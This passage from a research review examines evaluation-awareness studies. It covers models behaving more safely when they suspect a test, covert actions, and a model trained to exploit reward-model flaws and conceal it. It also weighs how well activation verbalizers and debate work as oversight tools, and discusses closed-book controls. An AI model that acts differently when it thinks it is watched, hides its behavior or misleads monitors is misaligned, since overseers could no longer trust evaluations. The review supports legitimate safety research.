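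The low rate of unsafe behavior also makes a small ω hard to interpret. If answers are classed only as safe or unsafe and 5% are unsafe, an ω of 0.06 corresponds to a change of about 1.3 percentage points, or a quarter of all the unsafe answers, and an ω of 0.12 to about half of them. If the answers were evenly split, an ω of 0.06 would mean a change of 3 points out of 50, which is much easier to dismiss. Knecht and colleagues acknowledge that the low rate limits what they could detect, and say that their results may not hold for models with weaker safety training.

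The removal results have another weakness. Most of the models needed several tries to finish without mentioning a test, and they often reached the limit of 20 attempts. The comparison leaves out cases where every attempt mentioned a test. Knecht and colleagues also note that a model may still suspect a test after it stops writing about one.

### Studies that found larger effects

Aranguri and Bloom (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*. They found that Kimi K2.5's remarks about being tested caused it to refuse more FORTRESS requests. Across the models and benchmarks they studied, such remarks appeared in roughly 3–6% of runs, and the refusal rate for harmful requests was 3 to 18 percentage points higher in those runs.

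Even if the remarks caused the whole 18-point difference in refusal rates, they would raise the overall rate by only about 1 point, because they appear in only 6% of runs. The effect could still be large on prompts that regularly elicit them, or in future models that make them more often.

Schoen and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, studied covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that inserting or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often the models acted covertly. This is more worrying than a change in refusals, because people who test for covert behavior need to know what a model does when it thinks nobody is checking.

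Nayan and colleagues changed the prompt rather than the model's reasoning. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 2,587 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. Hard refusals fell from 16.5% with the real version to 10.7% with the hypothetical one. Compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%), while ambiguous responses rose from 72.1% to 77.6%. The model refused less firmly, but the experiment gives little evidence that it became more willing to help with harmful tasks.

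A model might also refuse less when a task is called hypothetical because nobody could get hurt, even if it doesn't suspect a test. Signs of evaluation awareness in the model's reasoning rose only from 1.7% to 3.9% of responses.

Nayan and colleagues tested 35 models on 200 harmful requests, framed in several ways. Telling the models that a grader would assess their response lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If believing they were in a test had caused the first drop, the opposite message should have raised compliance. Perhaps both messages made the request seem more serious. The difference between the two messages is the better measure of test awareness, and it is only 1 percentage point, with compliance slightly higher when the models were told to expect a grader.

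Their check for random variation was also too easy to pass. They used 120 harmless prompts with identical wording and found differences of at most 0.8 points. Models presumably comply with harmless prompts nearly every time, so this result is weak evidence about variation on harmful prompts, which a model may refuse on one run and answer on the next. They should have repeated identical harmful prompts too.

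Even the direction of the effect may vary. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, point out that a model that notices a test may comply more readily with harmful requests if it sees no real consequences. The blog post *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that telling models that safety researchers would review their responses made Claude Opus 4.7 about 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests and Qwen3-235B 22 points more likely. These figures need caution because the effects shrank to between 5 and 7 points on broader sets of prompts, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing. The post also withdraws an earlier claim that Qwen's written remarks explained its change in behavior, because the result did not replicate on a fresh sample.

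### Why the studies may disagree

Both Knecht et al. and Aranguri and Bloom tested Kimi K2.5, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. The benchmarks are a more likely reason. FORTRESS presents harmful requests in the style of jailbreaks, and models comply with many of them, so refusals have plenty of room to rise. The models in the other study already behaved safely most of the time.

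The content of the remarks may also matter. Knecht and colleagues inserted a few general sentences that could fit any of their benchmarks, whereas a model's own remark usually refers to the specific request it was given. Zhuang and Aranguri distinguished remarks about a test of the model's abilities ("the user is testing my ability to follow instructions") from remarks about a test of its limits. Qwen3-32B refused 42.6% of the time after the first kind and 79.8% after the second, so an average over both would not describe either very well.

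They also inserted 11 such remarks into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test. In their main comparison, a remark about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse led to compliance rates 21.9 points apart. The paper is inconsistent about which kind raised compliance, so the result shows only that the wording mattered. The reference sentence was "The user is testing me", so the experiment compares different kinds of suspicion with each other rather than with no suspicion.

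The two studies also measured different outcomes. A model can decide to refuse as soon as it reads a request, but a covert action usually takes several steps, so a remark along the way about being evaluated has more chance to affect it. This might explain why Schoen and colleagues found an effect and Knecht and colleagues mostly didn't.

One way to narrow down the reason for the disagreement would be to insert Knecht and colleagues' remarks and neutral sentences into Kimi K2.5's reasoning on FORTRESS. A clear rise in refusals would point to the benchmark. If refusals didn't rise, the choice of remark or the way of editing the reasoning would be the better explanation.

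### Suspicion that the model doesn't write down

None of these edits can remove a suspicion that exists only in the model's activations. Donnelly and colleagues cite an AISI comparison of two Claude models that suggests this is a practical problem. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Anyone who counted only those remarks would have concluded that the newer model was much less aware of tests.

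Heidari and colleagues tested whether a probe's score for how test-like a prompt appeared correlated, across individual prompts, with how clearly the model's output said that it was in a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 for any of their six models, and random directions in the activations did about as well as the probe. The outputs hardly ever showed any awareness of being tested, so there was little variation to correlate. The result doesn't show that the two measures are unrelated, but it does make written remarks a poor substitute for measuring the model's internal representation of being tested.

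Researchers can also steer a model by changing its activations, for example by adding a direction associated with being tested. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, steering a model trained to react to tests made it act more as it did in tests, without a matching increase in how often it mentioned them. When the model did mention being tested, the remarks still seemed to reinforce the change in behavior. The paper also found that even capable models showed no evaluation awareness after instructions to reflect on their own thinking were removed from the system prompt, so the experimenter's wording may have caused some of the awareness in other studies.

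Experiments that alter a model's activations need their own controls. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the same reasoning. They then fixed 5,000 of these neurons at the level they usually had outside such sentences. Before this change, the models mentioned testing in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterward, they did so in at most 1.4%. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect on how often the models mentioned testing.

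In the model QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in runs that wouldn't have contained a remark. The loss of the written remarks explained only 4–10% of the fall. About half of the fall occurred more directly, because the same neurons also push the model's activations in a direction associated with refusing. When Feng and colleagues preserved that part of the neurons' output, about half of the lost refusals returned, but the remarks did not.

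A researcher who saw only that suppressing awareness lowered refusals would therefore have overestimated the role of awareness. About 40% of the drop in refusals remains after subtracting both parts. Suspicion that the model did not write down could explain the remainder, but so could any other function of the 5,000 neurons.

### Knowing how tests work

A model can also learn about testing during training. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on benchmarks, even without mentioning that they were being tested.

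This is close to parametric knowledge in the literal sense, because the models had learned facts about tests. Deleting sentences can't control for such knowledge. There is nothing to delete if the model never mentions a test, and if it does, the knowledge stays in the weights after the deletion. The comparison could therefore show no difference even if the knowledge had a large effect, because it can influence both sides equally.

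A suitable control has to vary what the model is trained on. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on documents about evaluations and another on documents of similar length and style about something else, such as building inspections. Both copies would answer test prompts and ordinary requests. If the first copy is safer than the second only on the tests, its knowledge of testing is a good explanation. If it is safer on everything, the documents may have taught it what good behavior looks like.

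The same problem affects models trained in the ordinary way, since the web contains many papers and discussions about safety tests. Producing a copy of a leading model trained without them would be difficult. The training data may also include public benchmarks and example test prompts, and a model could behave well on these because it learned the expected answers, whether or not it recognizes a test.

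### Models that mark the tests they notice

These controls would be easier to judge with a model that is known to act on its awareness. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, built one that changes its behavior in a harmless way. They first trained it on documents that described it as using Python type hints (optional notes about what kind of data a piece of code handles) during evaluation but not in ordinary use. Other documents described a certain cue as always meaning that it is being tested. They then trained it further to write the hints in evaluation settings. The extra hints it writes in a test indicate that it has noticed the test.

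Montoya, Haskins and Adams tested the removal method on models of this kind in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They resampled the reasoning until they could detect no remarks about evaluation. One model, based on Nemotron, still used type hints 7.0 points more often in tests than in ordinary use. A smaller model, based on Qwen3.5, used them 65.3 points more often.

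A researcher who counted only the remarks as awareness would think the second model changed its behavior for some other reason, even though it had learned to change its behavior when it noticed a test. Researchers who rely on deleting remarks should therefore try their method on such a model first. If the method misses an effect that they trained into the model, it could easily miss one in an ordinary model. The large difference between the two gaps also suggests that results depend heavily on how a model learned the behavior, so we can't use either figure to estimate how often ordinary models act on awareness they don't put in writing.

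Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its final answer whenever it believed it was in a test. They trained it on documents about a fictional family of models that behave this way, then trained it not to mention tests or the sign in its reasoning. Unlike type hints, the sign can appear in answers on any subject.

| Prompts | Answers with the sign (%) | With a notice that it is a test (%) |
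|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 |
| WildChat (real users' chats) | 14.8 | 62.1 |
| Agentic misalignment scenarios | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The model used the sign much more often on HarmBench when given the notice, which shows that the idea of a test can prompt the sign, as Donnelly and colleagues intended. Without the notice, though, the model used the sign far more on exam questions than on harmful requests, so it may mostly have been responding to the exam format. It almost never used the sign in the agentic scenarios, even when told that it was in a test. This could be because the model didn't believe the notice or because its training hadn't carried over to that kind of task.

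Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether methods that read activations could predict the sign before it appeared. None of the ten probes or two other kinds of method they tried worked reliably. Montoya and colleagues had more success, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71 for probes in their two models, but their probes seem to have had the easier task of separating test settings from ordinary ones. Donnelly and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had noticed each particular test, which an experimenter needs to know to remove the effect of awareness that the model doesn't write down from a comparison.

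### A document that did change the behavior

In some experiments, the context clearly mattered. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client used its product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model added concerns about this to the email. Singh and colleagues call this whistleblowing, although the model warned the investors, not an outside authority.

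They then replaced the surveillance material in the review with mundane content and left the rest of the task unchanged. The rate fell to 0%, so the model was evidently responding to the incriminating material and had no general habit of adding warnings to funding emails. When the review contained good news instead, the model cited it to strengthen the pitch.

In fewer than 10% of runs, the model remarked that the situation might be a test. It behaved almost the same way in those runs as in the others. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the setting was artificial but did not change its behavior. As with the other comparisons of this kind, the model may have suspected a test just as much in the runs where it didn't mention one.

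The fall to 0% doesn't establish whether the model had objected to the surveillance or had recognized a test of whether it would object. Evidence of a terrible secret in a company's files is also a sign of a test, so making the review mundane removed both the wrongdoing and that sign.

Smaller changes reveal more about its reasons. Removing only the ethical content lowered the rate from 65% to 35%, and removing several possible reasons together lowered it to about 3%. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference on its own, but lowered the rate noticeably once several of the other reasons were gone. This is overdetermination, in which the remaining reasons are enough to produce the behavior when one is removed. Testing only the change of country would have wrongly suggested that the country didn't matter.

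Singh and colleagues also kept the content the same and changed the email's recipient. The model raised concerns in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. The incriminating review was there every time, so a suspicion based on the review alone can't explain the variation. Singh and colleagues think the rate depended on the recipient's financial stake in the company.

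## Testing whether overseers need the evidence they are handed

In most of the experiments so far, the model under study was the one that received the context. In other safety experiments, an overseer, which may be a model or a person, receives evidence about another model, such as its activations or its arguments. The overseer then reports what that model was doing or judges whether an answer is right. When the overseer is correct, researchers tend to credit the evidence, but the overseer might have reached the same conclusion from prior knowledge alone.

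### Turning activations into text

An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Researchers run the model they want to understand, called the target, on some text, then copy its activations into the verbalizer's computation, usually along with a question. The verbalizer can answer in whole sentences, whereas a probe only gives a score for one property, such as whether a prompt looks like a test.

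Suppose the target reads a sentence about a woman called Alice, and the verbalizer correctly names her country. The target may have recalled the country, and the verbalizer may have read it from the target's activations. But the activations also encode the sentence, so the verbalizer may have recovered Alice's name from them and supplied the country from its own memory. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests which of these happens.

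They studied two methods on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral. Patchscopes needs no training and inserts a single token's activation. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts every token's activations into a verbalizer trained to answer questions about them. In the main test, the target and the verbalizer were versions of the same model. The questions came from earlier papers' evaluations of verbalizers and were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the question and the target's input text, but no activations. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

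| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 38 | 64 | 64 |
| Ministral | 27 | 61 | 68 |

The text alone did as well as LIT for Llama and better for Ministral, so a high score on these questions is no evidence that a verbalizer has extracted any information beyond the input. Patchscopes did worse, even though it produced one answer for each layer of the verbalizer and Li and colleagues counted a question as correct if any of those answers contained the right word.

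This control replaces the activations with the text they came from. Removing the activations would be too weak a test, because the verbalizer would have no information about which country or athlete the question was about. An investigator normally has the input text, so a verbalizer is only useful if it adds something to that text.

Li and colleagues also checked that the activations contain enough of the text for this explanation to work. They trained a model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. It averaged 64%, the same as LIT.

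### Facts that only the target has learned

A better test uses questions whose answers the target knows and the verbalizer doesn't. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including home country and favorite food, and trained the target on their biographies. In one version, the attributes matched stereotypes associated with each person's name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, but a model given only the text got 36% without training on the biographies.

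They then shuffled the attributes among the people, so that the attributes could no longer be guessed from the names. LIT's accuracy fell to 8% or less on every attribute. Its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In a third version, they made up the attributes, and both methods scored zero. That test is a little unfair to the verbalizers, since a model would struggle to produce an invented word it had never seen.

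Li and colleagues therefore trained the verbalizer on the made-up facts too. When both models had learned the facts, LIT averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35%. When only the verbalizer had learned them, LIT averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. They argue that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero in the second case. That standard is too strict, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and some guesses would be right. But guessing can't explain why the scores didn't drop when the target hadn't learned the facts. If the two sets of questions were comparable, the target's knowledge contributed nothing measurable to the scores.

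Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results in *Activation Oracles* from verbalizers with broader training. They trained each Activation Oracle on about a million examples: questions about a model's system prompt, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the text before or after an activation. They then ran their own version of the shuffled test, using oracles trained only on activations from before the target learned the biographies. On open models, the oracles' accuracy was about 14%, compared with 5% for a verbalizer without this training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%.

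The oracle could not get these facts from the names or its own memory, but it may have become better at guessing plausible foods and sports. Running the same oracle on activations from the original target, which never learned the biographies, would measure how often it guesses correctly. Any accuracy above that rate must come from what training added to the target.

The oracles' result on secret words is more convincing. Researchers had trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 to hint at a word without saying it, with a different word for each copy. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. An oracle that always guessed the same word would be right about 5% of the time, so the real oracle must have learned something from the activations.

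Even so, an investigator may not need the activations. A simpler method is to start a sentence with "The secret is" and let the target finish it. Oracles matched or beat the best methods of this kind on two of three secret-keeping tasks, but did worse on the third, where the target was following hidden instructions.

Even when an oracle's answer is correct and depends on the activations, it may overstate what the target had worked out. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine these clues and report "Irish" as though the target had concluded it. To show that the target had reached the conclusion, researchers must intervene, for example by changing the relevant activations and checking whether the target's behavior changes to match.

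Another control compares a verbalizer built from the target with one built from a different model. If the first does better, the general knowledge they share can't explain why. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports this advantage in all three kinds of task it studied. However, a copy of the target shares its particular knowledge and habits, so it may do well by predicting what it would do itself.

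### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) take a different approach to keeping a verbalizer honest. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

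1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E means an average over many examples. The score is 0 if the reconstruction is always the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This is a partial answer to Li and colleagues. A description made up entirely from the verbalizer's expectations couldn't distinguish one activation from another, so the second model couldn't rebuild the activation from it. But a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the description is true. The verbalizer first learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA first trained on entirely implausible guesses reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

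*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves the general point that descriptions can mislead a reader without lowering the reconstruction score. For example, if the first model swapped the words "king" and "queen" in every description and the second swapped them back before rebuilding the activation, the score would be the same, but the descriptions would mislead a person reading them.

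False claims are common. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the claims of four publicly released NLAs against the text the target had read. The text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of them. Some unsupported claims could correctly describe the target's own thoughts, but many were plainly invented, such as false names for a person the text named.

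The descriptions were still informative. Lek and colleagues had another model answer a question from the right description, and then from the description of a very similar text with a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" instead of "Alice lent Bob a book". Early in training, the average advantage of the right description rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 on a natural-log scale. An advantage of 1.2 means that the right description made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable as the wrong one did. The topic can't explain this gap because both texts share it, but the wrong description also misleads the answering model. Asking the question with no description would show how much of the gap comes from the right description helping.

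Denamganaï used a similar control to test whether an overseer could tell a true account of a conversation from close but false alternatives. Some false accounts look suspicious whatever the evidence, so each overseer first ranked the accounts using evidence from the wrong conversation. The score is how much of the gap between that ranking and a perfect one was closed by the right evidence. A language model reading the NLA's descriptions scored 12% when the target was Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% when it was Gemma-3-12B. The same model scored 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation the target had read, so they seem to capture the subject but lose the details.

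An overseer who can read the conversation has little use for such descriptions. They would be more useful for learning things the conversation doesn't reveal, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused the target's answer. Denamganaï tested this by running the target again without the hint. A probe could find this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Overseers who read them recovered little of the information once the test kept them from using their knowledge of the right answers. Presumably, an overseer who knows that an answer is wrong can guess that a misleading hint caused it.

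### Plausible thoughts about tests, plots and math problems

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any one of them showed awareness of being tested. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model never mentioned a test. But a verbalizer that recovers the wording of a benchmark question can recognize the benchmark even if the target model didn't.

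One of their experiments partly addresses this. They kept the prompts the same and pushed the target's activations along a direction associated with being tested. Measured awareness rose, and it fell when they pushed the opposite way. Since the prompts didn't change, recovering them can't explain these shifts. However, they had derived the direction from a prompt that told the model it was being tested, so the verbalizer may have picked up that statement rather than a belief.

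In another experiment, the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier research. Its makers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers in training, and then taught it to exploit those flaws and conceal it. The NLA sometimes named the study, although its own training text didn't include it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had built the NLA from the same Haiku model, so it could have drawn on information about the study in its own weights rather than in the activations it was given. Either source would help an auditor who wants to know what is hidden in a model, but only the activations could support a claim that the model was thinking about the study while writing a particular answer. Giving the NLA activations from a Haiku model that had never been trained on the study would show how often it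 names the study without evidence from the activations.

The researchers' best evidence comes from editing descriptions. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the target's activations. The target then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In a second case, changing "reward" to "penalty" altered the target's choice of numbers more than a random change did. Editing a description would be unlikely to have such specific effects if it were only the verbalizer's own guess.

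A verbalizer asked to report a model's reasoning may instead solve the problem itself. In a 2026 test, researchers gave Qwen3-8B competition math problems, made it answer immediately, and asked an Activation Oracle what it was computing. Given activations from the problem text, the oracle reliably produced plausible solutions with the right answer, and did so about as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong. The oracle had apparently recovered the problem from the activations and solved it. Scoring reports only on problems the target gets right would hide this, so the control is to compare them with reports on problems it gets wrong.

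As a control for NLAs in the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the problem statements and invented descriptions in the NLA's style. The best of ten invented descriptions let the second model rebuild the activation as well as the real description did, but a single one usually didn't.

The most important practical question is whether these tools help someone who already has the transcript. Anthropic's *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested this by giving agents a transcript and asking them to judge whether a certain edit to the prompt would change the target's behavior, as claimed. Some agents could also use an Activation Oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features. None of the tools improved the agents' predictions. Other agents or harder questions might still benefit, but comparing agents with and without the tools, when all of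 them have the transcript, is the right way to test a claim that reading activations improves oversight.

### What a judge knows before the debate

Debate is a proposal for supervising models that know more than their overseers. Two copies of a strong model argue for different answers, and a weaker model or a person judges which answer is right. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors. The context is the debate, so the no-context control is a judge who sees only the question and the two answers.

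In one common debate design, the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. A judge that doesn't see the debate should score about 50%, unless it knows the text or can spot the more plausible answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that every arrangement it tried beat this unaided judge. That included consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, who may be defending the wrong answer.

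Beating the unaided judge therefore shows only that the judge learned something about the hidden text. Debate must also beat consultancy before the gain can be credited to the contest between debaters. The 2024 paper has some evidence for this, since its judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

It is much harder to improve on an unaided judge when no text is hidden from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 finding by Kenton and colleagues that debate without a hidden text didn't consistently improve on judges who answered directly. Carro and colleagues tested newer judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each judge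 answered before and after reading a debate.

| Judge | Before the debate (%) | After the debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Gemini 3 Flash scored 96% with a debate and 93% without one, so the 96% alone would overstate how much debate helped. Only GPT-5.2 improved by more than chance could easily explain. Gemma did much worse after reading the debates, scoring slightly below random guessing.

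Carro and colleagues also tried to make judges ignorant by giving them false beliefs in the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 13% before the debate, and the debate lowered it to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% before the debate to 20% after it. These low scores probably reflect obedience to the prompt more than ignorance, as with closed-book prompts that forbid outside knowledge. A recovery may therefore only mean that the debate led the model to say what it already knew.

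People are a better test because many of them really didn't know the answers. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but barely changed after consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The consultancy result suggests that answering the same question twice doesn't improve accuracy by itself. But the debate group started below 50%, partly because the researchers had given about half the judges a false belief about the topic. The percentages imply 92 judges, and a group that size guessing at random would score at least as far from 50% as 57.6% about one time in six. The debates clearly changed minds, but it is less clear that they left judges more accurate than chance.

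When debate does improve on the unaided baseline, removing parts of it can show what caused the gain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) did this with code and logic problems, using a critic that challenges a proposed answer. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. Removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference, and most of the benefit came from a single independent critique.

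## Deciding which claims are invalid without the control

Whether a paper needs a control depends on what it claims. If a search agent answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the experimenter can report 80% accuracy without a control. But an agent that already knew those 80 answers would get the same score, so the score alone doesn't show that the agent found the answers by searching.

### Claims about searching and reading

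The claims "the model can find this out by searching" and "this score measures reading" both imply that the model would have done much worse without the search tool or the document. Only a closed-book run tests this, so without one the claims are unsupported, though they may be true. If the closed-book score is high, the model may still be good at searching, but the experimenter needs other questions to show it.

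*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) similarly recommends that when a benchmark requires world knowledge it isn't meant to measure, its designers test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores. The paper's main concern is models that fail because they lack the knowledge, whereas a closed-book run detects models that succeed because they already have it.

A paper may need the control for only some of its claims. *ResearchQA* (2026) tests how well models answer questions about scientific papers and cite their sources. In early trials, bypassing the retrieval system and putting the whole paper in the prompt made little difference to the quality of leading models' answers. The developers left this comparison out of the main results, partly because running it in full would have roughly doubled the cost. The omission doesn't affect their results on citations, which they can't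 score in the same way without the system, but it would seriously weaken a claim that the retrieval system made the answers more accurate.

Claims about a whole benchmark need a stricter test than a closed-book run of one model. Brown, Yang and colleagues gave a small language model the text of visual questions without the pictures or videos in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025). The model scored about 24% on MMStar, whose designers had tried to make the images indispensable, and about 25% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and distances in videos. By this measure, the two benchmarks look equally hard to answer without the visuals.

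They then trained the model on most of each benchmark's questions and answers, still without images, and tested it on the rest, rotating the split until they had tested every question. The score rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench, so VSI-Bench had more patterns for a model to learn. For example, the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". Another model, trained on 10,000 similar questions, improved by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them. It would therefore be mostly wrong to credit that improvement to better vision, and a closed-book run of the model before training wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

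### When memory and the page agree

A closed-book run can't show whether a model relied on a particular passage, because a model that can answer without the passage may still use it when it's provided.

Suppose a model has learned that Paris is the capital of France. An experimenter gives it a page that states this fact and asks which country Paris is the capital of. The model answers "France", and it gives the same answer when the experimenter removes the page and asks again. This shows that the model can answer from memory without the page. In the first run, though, it may have copied the answer from the page, recalled it, or done some of both.

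The first answer is overdetermined, meaning that the page and the model's memory were each enough to produce it. Success without the context therefore shows that the model didn't need the context, but the model may still have used it when it was there.

Text that contradicts what a model has memorized can show whether the model answers from the context or from memory. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) gives the example of a prompt stating that Paris is the capital of Italy. The table shows how two imaginary models would answer, one that copies from the context whenever it has one and one that always answers from memory.

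| What the page states | Model that copies | Model that remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | France | France |
| No page | France | France |
| Paris is the capital of Italy | Italy | France |

The models' answers differ only when the page contradicts what the models learned in training. If a model gave a third answer, such as Spain, the test would not show where that answer came from.

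Srikanth and Rudinger used the same logic when they edited the context of inference problems. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, so the right label was "contradiction". They changed the setting to the Sahara, which changed the right label to "entailment". A model that looked only at the hypothesis would give both versions the same label.

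Their models mostly used the context, but that result doesn't hold for every model. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that models given the full input may still rely on only part of it, depending on the task and the data. An experimenter therefore has to run the substitution on the specific task being studied.

*NepOOC-M* (2026), a benchmark for detecting captions that don't belong with their pictures, reports both controls. One system scored 93.3 with text and pictures, and its text-only version scored 94.0. This result alone shows only that the pictures were unnecessary. The researchers also trained a similar system with pictures, then tested it with the pictures swapped or blacked out. At most 1 of its 228 predictions changed in any run. A system that compared captions with pictures should have changed its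 answers far more often, so this one was evidently not using the pictures.

Removing a page can also change how readily a model uses its memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues of six models that had answered questions correctly closed-book. Once the prompt contained a passage, even an irrelevant one, the models abandoned those answers in more than 60% of cases. A closed-book answer can therefore overstate how much memory contributed when the page was there, though the effect may be smaller in current models.

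A claim about one answer also needs a test on that answer. If a model follows edited passages 90% of the time, any particular answer could still be among the other 10%. If several passages contain the same fact, changing only one may leave the answer unchanged because another still supports it (overdetermination). The experimenter should therefore change each passage separately and then all of them together.

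*HealthContradict* (2025) combines removal and substitution by asking medical questions with no context, with a correct document and with an incorrect one. It takes the questions a model gets right without context and counts how many the model gets wrong with the incorrect document, which is a fair measure of how easily documents mislead the model. It also takes the questions the model gets wrong without context, counts how many the model still gets wrong with the correct document, and calls this over-reliance on parametric knowledge. This second count doesn't establish over-reliance, because the model may have relied on the document but misunderstood it.

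### Claims about noticing a test

To claim that a model behaved well because it noticed it was being tested, an experimenter has to change the cue that suggests a test and compare the effect with that of a matched neutral change.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests when the prompt mentions a safety review, 78% when it mentions a billing review instead, and 70% when the experimenter deletes the sentence. Only about 2 points of the 10-point difference come from the review being about safety. The rest seem to come from having a sentence about any kind of review. Without the billing review prompt, the experimenter could wrongly attribute all 10 points to the model suspecting a test.

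The requests must stay equally harmful, or the model may have another reason to change its behavior. A paper also can't cite earlier work instead of making this comparison, because Heidari and colleagues describe the evidence on whether awareness changes behavior as mixed.

### When no separate control is needed

Some experiments already compare a model with and without the context, so they don't need another control. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that converts a document into a small set of extra weights, so that a model can answer questions about it without having it in the prompt. The system did better than the same model without the document, which serves as the control, and worse than the same model reading the whole document.

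Researchers can also avoid repeating the whole experiment closed-book if they invent the facts and show that the model doesn't know them. The check is needed even when the facts are invented. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new questions based on three existing question sets, with instructions to use entirely different facts and make the questions impossible to answer from memory. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still answered 18–53% of them correctly without the accompanying passages.

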